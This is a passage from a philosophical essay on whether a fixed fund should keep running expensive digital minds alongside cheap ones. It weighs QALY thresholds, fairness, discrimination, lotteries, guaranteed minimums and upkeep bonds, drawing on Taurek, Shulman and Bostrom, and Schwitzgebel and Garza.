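All 510 minds have the same quality weight, so the fund doesn't underrate the lives of the expensive ones. Kamm's point about limited options doesn't support an objection on their behalf either, because it supports counting Deepak's claim as equal to Valentina's, and the fund already counts all the minds' claims equally.

Some arguments against QALYs even support stopping expensive minds. Harris wanted a health service to save as many lives as it could, which here means running the cheap minds first. Someone behind a veil of ignorance, not knowing which mind they would be, would have a 99 per cent chance of running if the fund kept 505 minds and 67 per cent under the lottery.

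Non-linkage is the principle that one misfortune should not disqualify someone from help with another. It protects Ines because her blood condition has nothing to do with her failing liver. It doesn't rule out the threshold for digital minds, because a mind's running cost is part of the same need that the fund is deciding whether to meet. The principle would apply to repairs, however. If a fault damaged the memory of an expensive mind that the fund normally keeps running, refusing a $20 repair because another year of running costs $100,000 would be like refusing Grace her antibiotics.

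Defenders of health thresholds can also reply that agencies compare treatments rather than patients. The fund can't use this defence because it assesses each mind separately. Averaging across all 510 minds would protect the expensive ones too, since the average running cost is about $2,900, far below the threshold.

The complaint about fairness remains. If all the minds have equal claims, it seems wrong to give some of them no chance. The philosopher John Taurek described a similar case in which six people will die without a drug. David needs all of it, and each of the other five needs only a fifth. David has as much to lose as anyone else, and his only disadvantage is that saving him takes five times as much of the drug. Taurek denied that numbers matter in themselves and favoured tossing a coin. Lawlor, in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, argues that numbers do matter but need not settle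 the choice every time.

Tossing a coin is harder to defend when the fund has to choose between one expensive mind and 100 cheap ones. A toss would save 50.5 minds on average, while choosing the larger group would save 100. A view like Lawlor's could support giving David a chance and still favor saving the 100 here.

Research on public attitudes offers some support for the complaint. For *Treatment costs and priority setting in health care* (2009), McKie, Shrimpton and colleagues held six group discussions with 41 people in Victoria, Australia. McKie and his co-researcher Jeff Richardson had earlier defended QALYs with Peter Singer. Participants imagined dividing $12 million between two groups of equally ill patients. The money could treat 600 patients at $20,000 each or 300 at $40,000 each. Only three participants gave all of it to the cheaper group, and 30 rejected the principle that cheaper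 patients should come first. They cited fairness and leaving every patient a chance of treatment.

McKie and colleagues also describe a Spanish study in which an extra year of life cost one million pesetas for John and two million for Andrew. Three-quarters of respondents divided the budget so that both men gained 16.6 years, although this meant spending twice as much on Andrew. The equivalent for the 510 minds is to run every mind for eight months.

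But the costs in these studies differed by a factor of two, while the minds' running costs differ by a factor of 100. Most of the Australians accepted that some patients could be too expensive to treat. They were also thinking about people, and McKie and colleagues warn against generalising from such a small group. The studies suggest that many people would object to giving expensive minds nothing, but they are weak evidence that people would take four months from each of 500 cheaper minds to give two months to each of ten expensive ones.

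Whether the threshold counts as discrimination depends partly on whether expensive minds form a socially salient group. Lippert-Rasmussen defines direct discrimination as disadvantaging someone because they belong to such a group, and minds that need a lot of memory are not one yet. They could still complain of indirect discrimination, but if the $500,000 saves human lives, the fund could argue that their disadvantage is proportionate. That argument would be much harder to make if the money only paid for a small tax cut.

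### How a high running cost differs from a disability

A refusal would be less final for a digital mind than for Grace, because the fund can pause the mind and restart it later. Bostrom and Shulman think a person could survive as a computer emulation of their brain, much as people survive a coma, and a pause is even more like a coma. But a patient who never wakes from a coma has lost as much as one who died, so a pause is better than death only if somebody will eventually pay to end it. Even then, a mind restarted after 30 years may have lost its friends.

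The stored copy may not last that long either. Anthropic has promised to keep its models' weights for as long as the company exists, and Zvi Mowshowitz points out that this makes the models' survival depend on Anthropic's. He suggests arranging for someone else to take over. *Model weight preservation* calls Anthropic's commitment a good precedent but doubts that storing weights directly helps the models much.

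Whether a mind has copies may also affect how bad it is to stop it. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, imagine a being that splits into five almost identical ones. The death of one of them ten minutes later seems less tragic than the death of a unique individual. But they also imagine an 80-year-old woman with ten years left and an artificial twin with a thousand years left, and suggest that losing the twin is arguably worse. The possibility of copying a mind is therefore a reason to copy it before stopping it, but doesn't make its life less valuable if no copies exist.

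Running costs are also likely to fall, while the wages of Grace's carers probably won't. If better hardware cut the cost of running a given mind by a factor of 1.3 each year, a mind that costs $100,000 would fall below the $50,000 threshold in less than three years, and the fund could pause it until then. But after three years, the cost of a cheap mind would also have fallen, from $1,000 to about $455, so the expensive one would still cost 100 times as much. If the fund bases its threshold on what else the money could run, the threshold will fall too, and the expensive mind may never qualify.

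A company that builds a digital mind can decide how large it will be, whereas usually nobody decides that a person will have a disability. If the public always paid to keep expensive minds running, companies would have less reason to build cheaper ones, but the mind didn't choose its size. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a robot with human-level intelligence and emotions that costs $1,000 to build and $10 a month to maintain. After two years, its owner would rather spend the $10 on a magazine subscription and says the robot should be grateful for the time it has had. Schwitzgebel and Garza compare this with parents who painlessly kill their nine-year-old because they would rather buy a boat.

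This is a strong argument against letting the maker stop supporting a mind it made, but it doesn't show that the public has to pay when the maker can't. Engineers might be able to shrink an expensive mind until it cost little enough to meet the threshold. That could change its memories or character, though, and a mind might refuse for the same reason that some disabled people would refuse a cure.

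Expensive minds also have no history of oppression, so ranking minds by memory use would not confirm an old prejudice today, as a low ranking for disabled patients can. But Lippert-Rasmussen observed in reply to Hellman that social meanings can change. If a society spent decades stopping expensive minds first, people might come to regard such minds as inferior.

The lack of a history of organised contempt matters less for the complaint about cost itself. If it is unfair to refuse Ines because her operation costs an extra £180,000, it is unfair even though people with her blood condition have never faced such contempt. The same would be true of refusing to keep running a mind because it needs an unusual amount of memory.

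Bostrom and Shulman propose that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever material they run on. Two identical minds would therefore have equal status even if one ran on a cheap chip and the other on an expensive one. Bostrom and Shulman add that equal status doesn't always require equal treatment, and give the example of saving a younger patient over an older one because the younger will benefit more. The two minds would benefit equally from continuing to run, so this example doesn't justify stopping the one on the expensive chip.

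### When people cost more than digital minds

If the ten expensive minds were instead ten people who, like Grace, need a ventilator and carers at $100,000 a year each, the fund would keep all 500 digital minds running under the $50,000 threshold and let all ten people die. Dividing the budget equally would have the same result, because each share would be $1,961, enough for one of the digital minds but not for a person on a ventilator.

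A cost threshold could also exclude healthier people. Someone who needs $20,000 a year for food, housing and medical care falls below a threshold of $50,000 a year. But if $1,000 buys a year of digital life, a threshold based on opportunity cost could fall to $1,000, and very few people could live on that.

In a short emergency, the fund could pause the digital minds and use the money to keep the people alive, since a person who dies can't be restarted. The case for doing this is weaker if the shortage is permanent, because keeping all ten people alive would take the whole $1 million, and the 500 digital minds would have to stay paused for as long as the people lived.

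Shulman and Bostrom describe a similar problem with a universal basic income. If digital minds multiply quickly and have the same right to it as humans, the equal payment the state can afford will eventually fall below what a human needs to survive. If the state instead tries to provide equal benefits for its money, it will pay for a year of a digital mind's life rather than a day of a human's.

Mathers replies that non-discrimination doesn't require equal payments. Many countries give disabled people benefits that others don't receive, and few people think this discriminates against everyone else. A state could therefore give humans a higher basic income because they need more to live on. This is a good answer to the problem of equal payments, but it equally supports higher payments to digital minds that are expensive to run. Anyone who thinks a person should get $20,000 because they need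 it has to explain why the same need wouldn't entitle a digital mind to that amount.

One possible explanation is that people owe more to members of their own community. Shulman and Bostrom note that states already treat citizens more generously than foreigners in greater need. But they point out that digital minds could belong to the community as advisers, factory workers or personal assistants, and that people may have closer ties to them than to distant strangers.

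Digital minds might also gain more from each year than people do. Shulman and Bostrom call a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being a "super-beneficiary". They suggest that evolution has made human pains more intense than human pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal matters nearly as much. Engineers could design a mind whose pleasures were as intense as the worst pains. Its quality weight would then be above 1, which health economists don't allow. With a weight of 10 and a threshold of $50,000 per QALY, it could cost up to $500,000 a year to run and still meet the threshold.

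Shulman and Bostrom say that a simple utilitarian would have to give everything to such minds and let humanity die out once humans were no longer useful. The philosopher Robert Nozick used a similar creature, the "utility monster", to argue against utilitarianism. Mathers doubts that one mind's greatest pleasure can be more intense than another's, and suggests that a mind which never tired of a pleasure might get stuck repeating it. Many participants in Caviola and Saad's survey thought minds with over 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare were unlikely to appear soon after the first digital mind, and some doubted that such comparisons made sense. None of these objections affects the argument from low running costs, which holds even if every weight is 1.

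Uncertainty about whether digital minds have welfare gives humans some protection. Schwitzgebel (2023) warns in *The Full Rights Dilemma for AI Systems* that people may have to choose between sacrificing real human interests for systems that have no interests worth the sacrifice and gravely wronging systems that do have such interests. A fund could respond by multiplying each quality weight by the probability that the mind has welfare at all. If that probability were 10 per cent, a digital mind that costs $1,000 a year would cost $10,000 per expected year of life, which is still half the cost of a person who needs $20,000 a year. The adjustment would also revive the dispute about quality weights, because the fund would again rank lives by outsiders' estimates of what they are like.

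Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise that would give 99.99 per cent of resources to digital super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans. A utilitarian would consider this about 99.99 per cent as good as giving the digital minds everything. Shulman and Bostrom think humans might consider it more than 90 per cent as good as keeping everything, because digital minds would make the world so rich.

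Mathers objects that Shulman and Bostrom never explain the figure of 90 per cent, and assumes they mean that extra wealth does little for people who are already very rich. The compromise also depends on how far the economy has grown. With a 0.01 per cent share, humans would have as much as they have today only if total resources had grown 10,000-fold. Before that, it could leave them in extreme poverty. Shulman and Bostrom recognise the separate difficulty of making sure that digital minds keep to the arrangement once they greatly outnumber humans.

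"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" defends a protected share for humans partly by analogy with other groups that are expensive to support: "the elderly, the disabled, the white rhinos, and the British Royal Family". These groups are supported for very different reasons. People protect rhinos because they are rare, but disabled people have a claim to support as equal members of society. If humans' claim is like that of disabled people, it doesn't depend on whether the digital majority finds humans worth preserving, and expensive digital minds can make the same claim.

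### Other ways to share the budget

A single threshold is easy to apply, and it would disadvantage expensive people and expensive digital minds for the same reason. A separate budget for humans, as in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise, would at least stop them from competing with digital minds that cost a hundredth as much. But it would not help the ten expensive digital minds, who would still compete with the 500 cheap ones. The government would also have to decide the size of each budget. If it did so by population, the makers of digital minds could increase those minds' share by making more of them.

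A government might also limit the digital budget for environmental reasons. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that moral consideration of AI has to take account of the energy, water and minerals that AI systems use, and that ignoring the environmental damage they cause is incoherent. This is a reason to include that damage in the cost of keeping a mind running, but not a reason to think the mind matters less. People don't generally think that someone with a large carbon footprint has a weaker claim to medical care.

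The fund could instead guarantee every mind a minimum running time, such as a month a year. With a budget of $1 million, the guarantee would make little difference, because the fund can already run the expensive minds for six months. It would matter if the budget fell to $500,000, which is just enough to run the cheap minds all year. Running each expensive mind for a month would then cost about $83,000 in total, leaving enough to run the cheap minds for ten months instead of twelve.

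Many people might accept that sacrifice. In *Sharing and the Provision of “Cost-Ineffective” Life-Extending Services*, Richardson, Iezzi and Maxwell asked people to divide a budget between two patients with life-threatening illnesses. People shared the money in every scenario, including those in which one patient was less severely ill and had a treatment that was not cost-effective.

But a guaranteed minimum is easy to exploit. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine an AI that splits into a million minds, each of which claims unemployment benefit, and then merges again to spend the money. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that a universal safety net would soon require limits on how fast digital minds can reproduce. The fund could give the minimum only to minds that existed before a certain date or had permission to copy themselves, but a copy made without permission would need to run just as much.

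Lotteries are less useful here than in a hospital. Broome proposed them for goods that can't be divided, such as a liver, but the fund can divide running time. A lottery that stops 170 minds for a year is hard to justify when the same money could run every mind for eight months. A lottery could make more sense for a mind that would suffer from repeated pauses, or for the ten people on ventilators, who can't live for only part of the year. If the fund spent $500,000 on the 500 digital minds, it could save five of the ten people, chosen by lot.

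Anthropic followed none of these policies when it decided to keep Claude Opus 3 available. It chose the model for its character, its interest to researchers and its popularity with users, although it hopes to find a way of preserving models that is "scalable and equitable". A hospital that gave its last ventilator to the best-liked patient would cause outrage. The comparison is partly unfair to Anthropic, because the company doesn't know whether its models have any welfare, and much of the benefit it had in mind was to users. If it became likely that models have welfare, popularity would be a poor reason to run one rather than another.

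The makers of digital minds could also pay for upkeep in advance. Shulman and Bostrom ask what would happen if people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. They expect societies would restrict this, perhaps by requiring parents to post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs. They think similar rules could be acceptable for digital minds, since people would accept them for humans who could reproduce that fast.

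The size of the bond would depend heavily on future running costs. If a mind cost $100,000 a year to run and that cost fell 1.3-fold every year indefinitely, the total would be about $433,000. If the cost never fell and the bond earned 3 per cent a year above inflation, the maker would have to deposit about $3.4 million. If a regulator set the bond on the assumption that costs would fall and they did not, the mind's money would run out after a few years.

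Requiring a company to post a bond before it creates an expensive mind protects that mind better than a threshold does, because payment is arranged before anyone exists who could lose by it. The cost also falls on the company, which chose the mind's size. But a bond would make expensive kinds of mind rarer, and if a government demanded a similar deposit from parents who expected a disabled child, many people would rightly call that discrimination. Schwitzgebel and Garza note that choosing the features of an AI raises some of the same issues as disability and eugenics, which they call "notoriously hazardous moral terrain". The objection is weaker when the company could build a cheaper mind with an equally good life, and stronger when the expensive mind would be an emulation of a particular person's brain, because a high bond would then let only rich people survive as emulations.

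A bond can't help minds that already exist without one, or minds whose maker has gone bankrupt. For them, the fund would still have to divide its money. Running the cheap minds all year and the expensive ones for six months seems the best use of the $1 million, because it loses no running time overall and leaves no mind permanently stopped. The expensive minds could complain that they get only half as much life as the others. The fund could answer that giving each of them another month would take two months from every cheap mind, but that answer would be less convincing if the fund had money left over.
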